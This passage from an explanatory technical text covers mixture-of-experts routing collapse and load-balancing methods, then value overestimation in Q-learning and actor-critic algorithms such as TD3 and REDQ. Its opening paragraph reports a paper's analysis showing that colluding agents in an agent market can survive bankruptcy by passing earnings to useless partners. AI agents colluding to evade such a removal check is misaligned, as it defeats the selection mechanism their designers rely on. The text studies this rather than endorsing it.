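To test whether one agent could gain a monopoly, they added an agent with access to every tool to a group of specialists. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then dwindled to a single agent while the number of specialists kept growing. This is reassuring about a single strong agent, but less so about groups. According to the paper's analysis, bankruptcy removes a group of colluding agents only if every subgroup that might survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. If one agent earns 10 per task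 and gives 4 to each of two useless partners, who spend it all on rent, the group still gains 2 per task and can survive indefinitely.

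## Routing collapse in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that decides which experts process each token. Unless the designers add a rule, the router may never pick some experts, whereas the market that Qi and colleagues built from language-model agents gave every newcomer at least one turn. An expert that is never picked gets no training, and the router gets no evidence of what that expert could have done. Researchers call it routing collapse when a few experts end up with most of the tokens for this reason.

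Most leading open language models of 2026 use a mixture-of-experts design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). The design is appealing because a model can have a great many parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token.

### Experts, scores and top-k selection

A mixture-of-experts layer takes in a vector u, which represents one token at that point in the network, and produces a vector h. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write the calculation as

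h = u + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u)

where FFNᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is the weight on its output. The router first gives each expert a score, sᵢ = G(u·eᵢ), in which eᵢ is a learned vector for expert i and G turns the product into a positive number. It then keeps the k highest scores:

gᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the k highest scores, and 0 otherwise

Suppose k is 2 and four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on a token. The layer runs only the first two and adds 0.5 times the first output and 0.3 times the second to u. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the router chose 6 of 64 experts for each token, and two further "shared" experts processed every token.

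Backpropagation trains the experts and the router together to predict the next token. The gradient that reaches an expert is proportional to its weight gᵢ, so an expert outside the top k learns nothing from that token. Training raises the router's score for a chosen expert if a larger weight on that expert's output would have improved the prediction. This score serves as the expert's credit because it determines whether the expert runs and how much its output counts. Comparing the predictions with the training text provides an outside check, but only for the experts that ran.

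### How a small lead becomes permanent

Suppose two experts start with losses of 1.00 and 1.02 on the same kind of token, and the router always picks the one with the lower loss. Each update cuts the chosen expert's loss by 1 per cent. After 100 updates, the first expert's loss is about 0.37 (0.99^100), while the second expert's is still 1.02. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.65, so the router keeps choosing the first expert. If the second expert could have improved by 2 per cent per update, the same training would have brought its loss to about 0.14, but the losses the router compares don't reflect this because the second expert is never trained.

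The first expert in this example affects the data behind its evaluation, but neither expert tampers with a score. Being chosen gave the first expert training that the second also needed, and left the router with no fresh evidence about the second. By the end, the first expert really is better, and its credit reflects that. Whether that credit is too high depends on the reference alternative, as in Zhang's definition of contribution. The first expert lowers the loss by 0.65 compared with the second expert as it stands, but raises it by 0.23 compared with a second expert that had received the same training.

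Real routers learn scores instead of measuring every expert's loss, and they choose separately for each token, so collapse is usually partial. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained nine models without balancing, each with 16 to 64 experts per layer and an eighth of them active on each token. On average across layers, the busiest expert handled between 5.4 and 7.4 times its fair share of tokens; the maximum possible was 8 times. Between 5 and 24 per cent of the experts received less than a hundredth of their fair share.

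Routing can also change the inputs. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* argues that learning to route encourages tokens to cluster around the experts' vectors, which makes it easier for the router to repeat its earlier choices.

The initial lead may come from the random starting weights alone. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied how a router distributes tokens before training. Even a random router spreads tokens well if the vectors that reach it are diverse, but if they are nearly alike, it ranks the experts in nearly the same order for every token and keeps choosing the same few. Vectors tend to become more alike in deep networks, and Wang et al. argue that scaling by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, improves both the initial balance and the stability of training.

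It also reports that Muon, a recent optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), preserves the initial balance better during training. The main test, as Hernanz describes it, used a model of 500 million parameters, mathematical text and no balancing. Over the first 1,000 steps, expert use became uneven under the older optimiser AdamW and stayed more even under Muon, but each optimiser was run only once. Hernanz's own small models showed the same pattern on average across layers. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, however, Muon's busiest expert reached 7.7 to 7.9 times its fair share, out of a possible 8, so starting with balanced use evidently does not protect every layer.

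### A penalty for uneven loads

For years the usual remedy was an extra term in the training loss. Its standard form comes from the Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer published in 2022, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If all the experts have equal shares, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N, and L = N × N × 1/N² = 1. If one expert takes everything, L = N. Designers multiply this term by a small coefficient α and add it to the prediction loss.

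Since fᵢ is a count, it has no gradient, and training can reduce L only through Pᵢ. The gradient with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ, so an expert with 70 per cent of the tokens gets seven times the downward push of one with 10 per cent. The probabilities sum to 1, so the net effect is to move probability from experts with more tokens to those with fewer.

The balancing loss takes no account of which expert predicts best. Suppose half the text is computer code and one of four experts is by far the best at predicting it. The prediction loss raises that expert's score on code, while the balancing loss lowers it, because 50 per cent is twice the expert's fair share. Training updates the router's weights using the sum of the two gradients. Hou and Yurtsever show that if the prediction loss keeps favouring uneven use, the router settles where the gradients cancel. Some imbalance remains, and a larger α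 reduces it without removing it. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 0.01 and found that small values allowed routing collapse, while large ones made predictions noticeably worse.

### DeepSeek's bias

Wang and colleagues, working at the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the balancing loss and gave each expert a bias bᵢ. The router picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but still weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, the system updates every bias:

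bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

With u set to 0.001, an expert becomes slightly harder to select after handling too many tokens and slightly easier to select after handling too few. No gradient passes through the bias, so the balancing rule does not directly change the router's weights.

Suppose k is 1, expert A scores 0.60 on every token and expert B scores 0.55. After each batch A's bias falls by 0.001 and B's rises by 0.001, so B starts to receive tokens after about 25 batches. Its output then has a weight of 0.55, which is the router's own estimate of B without the bias. An earlier method shared out resources in a similar way by letting rules breed only with others in the same niche.

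Wang and colleagues compared the bias with a balancing loss whose α was 0.001, using a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion. Using the bias instead of the loss lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger, or about 0.6 per cent in each. It improved balance much more. With the balancing loss, the busiest expert's load on held-out text exceeded its fair share by 72 per cent in the smaller model and 52 per cent in the larger. With the bias, the excess was 4 per cent in both.

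DeepSeek later used the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and V4. Hernanz lists GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 among the other models that adopted it, and notes that some also keep a small balancing loss. Kimi K3 sets its biases more directly. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that a balanced expert should serve k/N of the tokens, so the method measures how far each token's score for an expert falls short of selection and picks the bias that would admit that fraction.

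*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) explains why such a simple rule can work. The ideal assignment would maximize the total score while giving each token k experts and each expert the same number of tokens. Solving this problem for every layer and batch would take too long. The biases act like prices in this problem, making a popular expert more expensive until it receives fewer tokens, and each update moves these prices one small step. Unlike the agents in the Hayek machine, an expert earns nothing from its price.

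Han and Zhong prove that if the scores stay fixed and u is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of its target and stays there. Their models had 64 experts, 6 of them active, and about 262,000 tokens in a batch, so the target was 24,576 tokens per expert. A deviation of 63 tokens is about 0.3 per cent of that. For scores that vary at random, they show that the total shortfall from the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically if the updates shrink over time. Hernanz points out that the scores do not respond to the bias in either analysis. The theory therefore leaves out the feedback loop that made balancing necessary, in which selected experts receive training that changes the scores.

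Han and Zhong trained 216 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to compare settings. At its best settings for prediction, the bias reached a validation loss of 3.654, against 3.690 for the balancing loss. But the balancing loss gave slightly more even loads, with an imbalance of 0.074 against 0.089. Both groups found that models trained with the bias predict better, but they disagree about which method balances loads better.

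The bias also takes time to work. Hernanz found that, in models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters, training most of the network with Muon gave the vectors entering the first mixture-of-experts layer a shared direction, so every token favoured the same experts. The difference between two biases can grow by at most 0.002 per batch, so cancelling a preference of 0.8 takes at least 400 batches. Meanwhile, the busiest expert handled on average four to seven times its fair share. Subtracting the average vector from the router's input removed this early overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps.

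Similar trouble can occur in much larger models. Hernanz cites Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model trained using AdamW with both a bias and a balancing loss. In its first mixture-of-experts layer, the busiest expert's load rose from 4.8 times its fair share early in training to about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2.

### Letting the experts choose

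Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, selects tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Each expert receives the same number of tokens, those with the highest scores for it, so the loads are always equal and the router needs no balancing loss.

A language model, however, has to predict each token from the ones before it. Under expert choice, whether an expert accepts a token depends on the scores of competing tokens, including later ones. If a later token takes an earlier token's place, the earlier token is processed differently, which changes the information available for predicting the next token.

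Wang and colleagues calculate that the expert assignments in each layer can carry more than k log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token, where k is the average number of experts per token, N is the total number of experts, and R = k/N. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, that is 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15.

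They looked for this leak in a model with 2 billion parameters. When experts chose tokens from within groups of 512, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10 per cent. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them removed the drop, which is strong evidence that the model was using information about later tokens.

In this case, a remedy for uneven loads inflated credit. The model's score improved because its routing leaked part of the answer from later tokens. That help disappears when the model writes new text, because later tokens don't exist yet. The test doesn't show how much leaks under ordinary conditions, because the abnormal drop did not appear with groups of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. Qiu and colleagues mention later work that avoided the problem with extra routers and training phases, but only for two experts.

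### Even loads and better predictions

If routing collapse wastes much of a model, balancing should improve its predictions. In Hou and Yurtsever's experiments it made almost no difference. They trained for 33,000 steps and changed the data halfway through, in one version from books to computer code. Their own method adjusts each bias in proportion to how far the load is from its target, instead of by a fixed step. These are the results for 64 experts at the end of training on code:

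| Method | Busiest expert's load (fair share = 1) | Experts below a quarter of their fair share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 7.1 | 45.4% | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 2.3 | 0.2% | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek's bias | 1.8 | 0% | 3.31 |
| Proportional bias | 1.4 | 0% | 3.30 |

The balanced results are averages over six runs, while the unbalanced model had only one. Even so, the unbalanced model predicted code as well as the others did, though nearly half its experts were badly undertrained.

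*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) suggests a reason. In its test, two experts, each with a bottleneck of only four units, learned to recognise handwritten digits. Without balancing, accuracy fell as the loads became more uneven, and a balancing loss largely prevented this. When the experts were wide enough, though, one could solve the whole task, and collapse hardly mattered. Perhaps the favoured experts in Hou and Yurtsever's models also had enough capacity for the data. Balanced loads still save time and hardware when the experts run on separate chips, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

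How designers measure balance can matter more than how even the loads are. Large models train on many chips, each handling a "micro-batch" of only a few sequences. Common training software calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. If a micro-batch contained only code, the loss pushed the router to spread that code evenly over all the experts, so no expert could specialise in it.

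Qiu and colleagues instead added up the expert counts across many chips before calculating the loss. An expert could then take a large share of the code as long as it took less of something else. They tested this on models of three sizes:

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, micro-batch | Perplexity, wider batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | 120 billion | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion parameters | 400 billion | 5.778 | 5.603 |
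| 43 billion parameters | 120 billion | 5.862 | 5.779 |

Perplexity with DeepSeek's bias also fell, from 8.521 to 8.080 in the smallest model. The bias did worse than the balancing loss when both used micro-batches, and their ranking in other studies may depend partly on whether those studies used micro-batches.

A larger batch contains both more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating the loss from a random sample of the whole batch that was no bigger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so variety accounted for nearly all of the gain. Experts also specialised more with the wider batch. Many handled more than 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematical text, whereas with micro-batches no expert handled more than 15 per cent of the tokens from any domain they examined.

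Another of their tests shows that routing patterns form early. A model that used the wide batch from the start reached a perplexity of 7.199, and one that never used it reached 7.383. A model that switched to the wide batch after a tenth of training reached 7.283, recovering just over half of the difference.

### Experts that become too similar

Balancing can also create a feedback loop. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that a balancing loss sends some tokens to experts that do not suit them. Those experts then train on much the same tokens as the others and become more alike. As they do, the router's scores become more uniform and its choices closer to random. The loads stay even throughout, and a router that picked experts at random would also bring the Switch Transformer's balancing loss close to 1, its value under uniform routing.

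Guo and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. One penalises overlap between the outputs of experts chosen for the same token, and the other rewards variation in the router's scores. In fine-tuning experiments on 11 benchmarks, this reduced overlap between experts by up to 45 per cent and improved results by up to 23.79 per cent over training with a balancing loss alone, while keeping load balance similar. These are best cases from adapting a model to particular tasks, where specialisation should matter most.

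The bias leaves the router's preferences more intact but still overrides them when experts are selected. Hou and Yurtsever trained OLMoE, an open model, further on code with each method. The model reached a perplexity of 2.19 on code with every method. On text like its earlier training data, perplexity was 7.36 with DeepSeek's bias and 7.39 with the proportional one, against 7.21 with a balancing loss and 7.23 with no balancing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 46 per cent with either bias, 49 with the balancing loss and 50 without balancing. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the stronger balancers sent code to experts that held older knowledge, and that training on the code overwrote it. The model did forget most with the methods that balanced best, but they did not trace individual experts to confirm the cause.

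### Testing experts that were not chosen

None of these balancing methods gives the router information about what the unchosen experts would have done. An earlier design, Autonomy-of-Experts, came closer by running the first part of every expert on every token, then completing the computation only for the experts that responded most strongly. It predicted well, but in one comparison it took 1.6 times as many training hours as an ordinary model.

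Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, developed an approximation that needs less compute. They treat the router's vector for each expert as a stand-in for the tokens the expert receives. At each training step, they add a little noise to these vectors, feed each one through the first part of every expert and measure how strongly each expert responds. An extra loss applies whenever another expert responds more strongly to expert i's stand-in than expert i does, or expert i responds more strongly to another stand-in than to its own. With 64 experts, this takes 4,096 measurements per layer, regardless of the number of tokens in the batch.

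Lv and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, it raised the MMLU score from 63.5 to 64.6 and the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 47.2 to 49.1. Gains on two mathematics tests were only 0.4 and 0.6 points. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the balancing loss changed by about 0.00001, so the better scores did not come from more even loads.

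The method regularly tests every expert, but it uses strength of response as a proxy for good predictions, and an expert could respond strongly and still be wrong. The pair of conditions does block the simplest way to inflate this measure, which is to enlarge all of an expert's weights. The expert would then also respond more strongly to the other stand-ins, and the loss would rise.

### Experts that die under even loads

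Tokens can be spread evenly across experts even when the experts contribute almost nothing. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 60 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, 8 active experts per token and DeepSeek's bias. The loads eventually evened out, and the training and validation losses fell normally. But in the lowest mixture-of-experts layers, the experts' weights kept shrinking until they were less than a tenth of their initial size. Switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

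They trace the failure to early training. Once the layers above no longer rely on a lower layer, its experts receive hardly any gradient. AdamW normally compensates for small gradients, but the small constant that prevents division by zero in its formula limits how far it can do so. When gradients fall below that limit, weight decay, which routinely shrinks all the weights, outweighs the learning. Using Muon, or a smaller constant in AdamW, kept the weights at a normal size, but scores on later tests improved little, if at all.

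Li, Jin and colleagues describe a related failure in models of about 50 billion parameters with 512 experts per layer, where every expert can receive its fair share of tokens while many learn to do much the same thing. In early layers, the router often scored the experts it selected only slightly higher than the next-ranked ones. In later layers, a minority of experts tended to dominate the output. Li and colleagues therefore propose measuring each expert's share of the output weights as well as its share of the tokens. This matters for DeepSeek's method because the bias affects only which experts are selected. If two experts process equal numbers of tokens, but one has a typical weight of 0.60 and the other 0.02, the second contributes little to the output and receives a much weaker gradient.

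Some released models depend heavily on the bias to keep their loads even. In Kimi K3, Jin and colleagues found layers where the bias excluded the router's top-ranked expert for more than 70 per cent of tokens. It occasionally promoted experts the router had ranked below 400th.

*How to Loop MoE* (2026) points out that measures of load and router confidence do not depend on what the experts produce, so even a set of identical experts can pass them. The Motif 3 language model's developers therefore monitor the size of each expert's output weights and the similarity between experts' outputs, as well as token counts (*Motif 3*, 2026). These measurements can reveal experts whose output weights are shrinking or that duplicate one another, but switching experts off remains a more direct test of whether the model needs them.

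Jin and colleagues' most successful remedy was to evaluate the first mixture-of-experts layer separately from the layers above it. For a short period at the start of training, they added an extra loss that required this layer's output to predict the next token by itself. In a model with 180 billion parameters, they applied this loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse, improved both validation loss and load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The benefit lasted after they removed the extra loss, apparently because the upper layers had come to rely on the lower experts' output.

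## Overestimation in actor-critic learning

Jin and colleagues' extra loss compared one layer's output directly with the training text. A reinforcement-learning policy's individual actions can rarely be checked so directly, because their consequences may arrive hundreds of steps later. Actor-critic learning therefore trains the component, a policy called the actor, using an evaluator called the critic, which estimates future reward. If the critic overestimates an action's value, training moves the policy towards that action, and the policy's choices then affect what the critic learns.

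### How a critic trains a policy

The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, the critic moves its estimate towards a target:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would take next. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. Each target then consists of 99 points of estimate and only 1 point of measured reward, which serves as an outside check.

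In robot control, an action is usually a set of continuous quantities, such as the torque at each joint. A common way to train the policy is to follow this gradient, averaged over many states:

∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇π(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate, which shows how to change the action to raise the estimate. The second shows how to change the policy's parameters to produce that change in the action. Neither factor contains a measured reward, so the policy learns about rewards only through the critic.

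For example, suppose the true value of a steering angle a is −a², so driving straight ahead is best. The critic has learned this curve, except for a false bump of height 1 near a = 0.8, so it rates that angle at 0.36 instead of −0.64. If the policy starts near the bump, the gradient moves it to the peak and keeps it there, although the critic correctly rates driving straight at 0. Once the policy steers at 0.8, the poor results should gradually flatten the bump. By then, however, the inflated estimate has entered the targets for earlier states, and the policy can move on to another error.

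### The highest of ten estimates

Researchers first worked out the size of this effect for Q-learning, which has no separate policy. It simply takes the action with the highest estimate and uses that estimate in its target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that taking the maximum turns harmless noise into a systematic error. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is usually one with a large positive error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. The expected maximum is therefore

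∫ x · 10Φ(x)⁹φ(x) dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of a single error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the same figure from work on business decisions by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who called the effect the optimizer's curse. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two options and 0.85 for three.

Thrun and Schwartz used errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, for which the answer is simpler. With n equally good actions, the expected maximum is

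c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ten actions and ε = 1, the bias is 0.82. It is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that no error could make another action look better. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to cause more trouble in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, than in board games, where there are often only a few good moves.

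Overestimation doesn't require random errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero. If there are m actions and the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 1/3 for ten actions and C = 1.

### How bootstrapping carries the error backwards

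In an ordinary average, an error of 1.54 would stay at 1.54. Bootstrapping passes it to the previous state, where taking another maximum adds to it. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, each state offers ten actions, and each estimate has a fresh unit error. If the estimates k steps from the end are too high by bₖ on average, then

bₖ₊₁ = γ(bₖ + 1.54)

With γ = 0.99 and b₀ = 0, the bias is about 1.5 after one step, 14.6 after ten and 152 in the long run. Real errors are less regular, but the calculation shows how modest errors at each step can accumulate into a bias far larger than any reward.

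Thrun and Schwartz worked out when overestimation would prevent a learner from finding the best route to a goal. The last move earns a reward of 1, and the move before it should be worth γ. If the estimate for the last move is too high by c, the earlier move is instead valued at γ(1 + c). Once that exceeds 1, being further from the goal looks better than being next to it. With five actions and ε = 0.1, this happens when γ is above 0.9375. For a 60-step path with five actions, their analysis requires ε to be below 0.0094. In their tests with a simulated robot, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of their weaker networks often produced estimates 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1.

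Q-learning with a lookup table can also overestimate values if the rewards are noisy. Hado van Hasselt tested this in *Double Q-learning* (2010) on simulated roulette with 170 kinds of bet and an option to walk away. Almost every bet lost an average of 5.3 cents per dollar, so the best choice was to walk away, which paid $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, standard Q-learning with one common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better schedule, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64, still higher than the value of walking away.

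### One estimate to select and another to evaluate

Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and use each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, the algorithm finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next state, but uses B's estimate of its value:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

The roles switch when B is updated. If a lucky run of rewards raises A's estimate of an action's value, the same luck does not raise B's estimate, because B is trained on different rewards. In the roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

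Separating the two estimates does not generally remove the bias. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and both sets of estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A picks the better action 76 per cent of the time, so B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. With a single set of estimates, the maximum would average 1.20. The true maximum is 1, so separation replaces an overestimate of 0.20 with an underestimate of 0.24.

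The method also depends on how far the two sets of errors are independent. Return to the ten actions worth 0, and let ρ be the correlation between an action's error e in the selecting estimate and its error e′ in the evaluating estimate. If both errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, then

e′ = ρe + √(1 − ρ²)u

where u is noise unrelated to e. Picking the action with the highest e makes e average 1.54, but u still averages 0. The remaining bias is therefore 1.54ρ. With ρ = 0.8 it is about 1.23, so the second estimate has removed only a fifth of the problem. To remove nine-tenths, ρ would have to be 0.1.

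### Atari games and a delayed copy

Van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind returned to the problem in 2015, after the company's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play Atari games from the screen image. They compared DQN's estimated returns with its actual returns and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell as the estimates rose.

Overestimation does harm when the errors differ between actions and bootstrapping spreads the wrong ranking to other states. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions stays the same. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

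Their fix, Double DQN, avoided training a second network. DQN already kept an older copy of its network, called the target network, to hold the training targets steady. In Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the target network evaluates it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. The score rose from 70 to 180 on Asterix but fell from 63 to 21 on Centipede.

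An older copy of a network shares many of its errors. Right after each copy is made, the two are identical, so ρ is 1 and Double DQN behaves like ordinary Q-learning. For this reason, van Hasselt and colleagues lengthened the interval between copies from 10,000 steps to 30,000 in a tuned version. In a harder test that started from positions in human games, the tuned version's median score was 116.7, against 88.4 for the untuned version and 47.5 for DQN. The tuned version also used less random exploration and a different last layer, so the longer interval accounts for only part of the gain.

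Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two sets of estimates. One version used two separate networks. The other used a single network with two output layers, so its estimates shared most of their parameters. Across 57 games with five runs each, the shared version usually overestimated slightly less than Double DQN. The separate networks overestimated far less and mostly underestimated.

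Both versions played better than Double DQN overall, but the version with shared layers had the higher median score. Separating the estimates more completely therefore reduced the bias further without clearly improving play. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the shared layers cause much of the remaining overestimation, but they caution that these layers also learned from twice as much data per update. The two estimates also drew on the same store of past experience, which made their errors more alike.

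### Why separation weakened with a separate policy

An actor-critic policy changes its actions gradually and never computes a maximum, so it was not obvious that it would have the same bias. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does under mild assumptions. They compared two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic's slope and one that follows the slope of the true value:

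- The critic rates the first new policy at least as highly as the second, because the first update was the best way to raise its rating.
- If the critic does not underrate the second policy on average, its rating is at least that policy's true value.
- The second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's, because the second update was the best way to raise true value.

Together, these mean that the critic's rating of the first policy, the one training produces, is at least as high as that policy's true value.

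To see whether this happened in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a leading actor-critic algorithm of the time, on two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the actual returns from 1,000 episodes. They plotted both and described a very clear overestimation, but didn't give its size as a number.

An actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG. Policies change slowly in actor-critic learning, and the target network moved only 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic at each update. The two critics were so similar that the second provided little independent evidence, which corresponds to ρ close to 1 in the earlier calculation.

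A version of the original Double Q-learning, with two policies and two critics, did better but still overestimated values. Each critic appeared in the other's training target, and both learned from the same stored experience. In some states, the second critic gave an action a higher value than the first critic, whose errors had led the policy to choose it.

### What TD3 changed

Fujimoto and colleagues combined three changes in an algorithm called TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient). Its target is

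y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action plus a little random noise, and slowly changing copies of both critics and the policy supply the values on the right.

When the target uses the lower of two estimates, adding a second critic can never raise it. In the example with ten worthless actions, suppose critic 1 selects the action. If the critics' errors are independent, the lower estimate averages −0.05, so almost no bias remains. But taking the minimum cannot remove an error that both critics share, so when their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the lower estimate averages about 1.1, not much better than the 1.23 from the second critic alone.

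TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates, which allows the critics' errors to shrink before the policy changes again. Fujimoto and colleagues motivated this with a test on a simulated hopping robot. When they kept the policy fixed, the critic's estimates stabilized with or without a slowly updated target network. When the policy was learning from the critic, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge. This suggests that the instability came more from the feedback loop between policy and critic than from noise in the critic alone.

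The random noise in a′ reduces the error from narrow false peaks in the critic. Suppose one such peak is 10 points high and 0.1 wide, and the policy's action is at its centre. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in TD3, leaves the action within the peak only about a fifth of the time, so on average the peak adds about 2 points to the target instead of 10.

TD3 did well on a standard set of simulated robots. Its best average return on Ant, a four-legged robot, was 4,372, while the best of the rival algorithms reached 1,822. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it reached 4,683 against 3,318. The table shows what happened when Fujimoto and colleagues removed one change at a time, with average returns over ten runs near the end of training:

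| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the added noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
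| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The minimum mattered most, especially on Ant, where removing it reduced the return by four-fifths. On HalfCheetah the minimum made no useful difference, and the Double DQN version scored highest although it overestimated more. Designers care about return, but these differences in return don't show exactly how much each change reduced the bias.

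### Underestimation and larger groups of critics

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can make the result too low. If the policy has stopped changing and the critics have independent standard normal errors, the lower estimate is on average about 0.56 below the true value. Bootstrapping can increase this bias to about 56 when γ is 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because a policy avoids actions that look bad and so doesn't spread their errors. This is reasonable, but the errors also last longer, because the policy rarely tries the actions that would correct them. TD3 adds noise to its actions during training, which tests only nearby alternatives. Some later work therefore tries to raise the estimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), for example,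 starts from TD3 and treats its underestimation as the main problem.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, looked for a way to adjust the bias in either direction. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics. For each update it picks two at random, uses the lower of their estimates in the target and trains all ten towards that target. The policy learns from the average of the ten critics' estimates.

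They proved that, in a simplified setting with independent errors, the bias added by an update depends on how many critics the minimum is taken over, not on the total number of critics. With ten equally good actions and unit errors, the bias is 1.54 when the best action is chosen using a single critic's estimates. It falls to about 0.67 using the lower of two estimates for each action, about 0.26 using the lowest of three, and almost exactly 0 using the lowest of four. Using the lowest of five or more makes the bias negative. Increasing the total number of critics makes their average less noisy.

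REDQ was designed to learn quickly from little experience, and it made 20 updates per environment step. Repeated updates on the same data tend to increase overestimation. SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm with two critics, did poorly on the two hardest robots when Chen and colleagues ran it with 20 updates per step. The bias in its value estimates fluctuated during training and differed greatly between states. REDQ's bias stayed small, negative and almost the same everywhere, so it did little to change the ranking of actions. Halfway through training, REDQ scored on average 1.4 times as much as MBPO, a method that learns a simulator of its environment.

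On Ant, taking the minimum over all the critics in a group of more than three ruined learning and made the estimates extremely negative and unstable. A large group also takes a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes REDQ as computationally intensive and looks for ways to use fewer critics.

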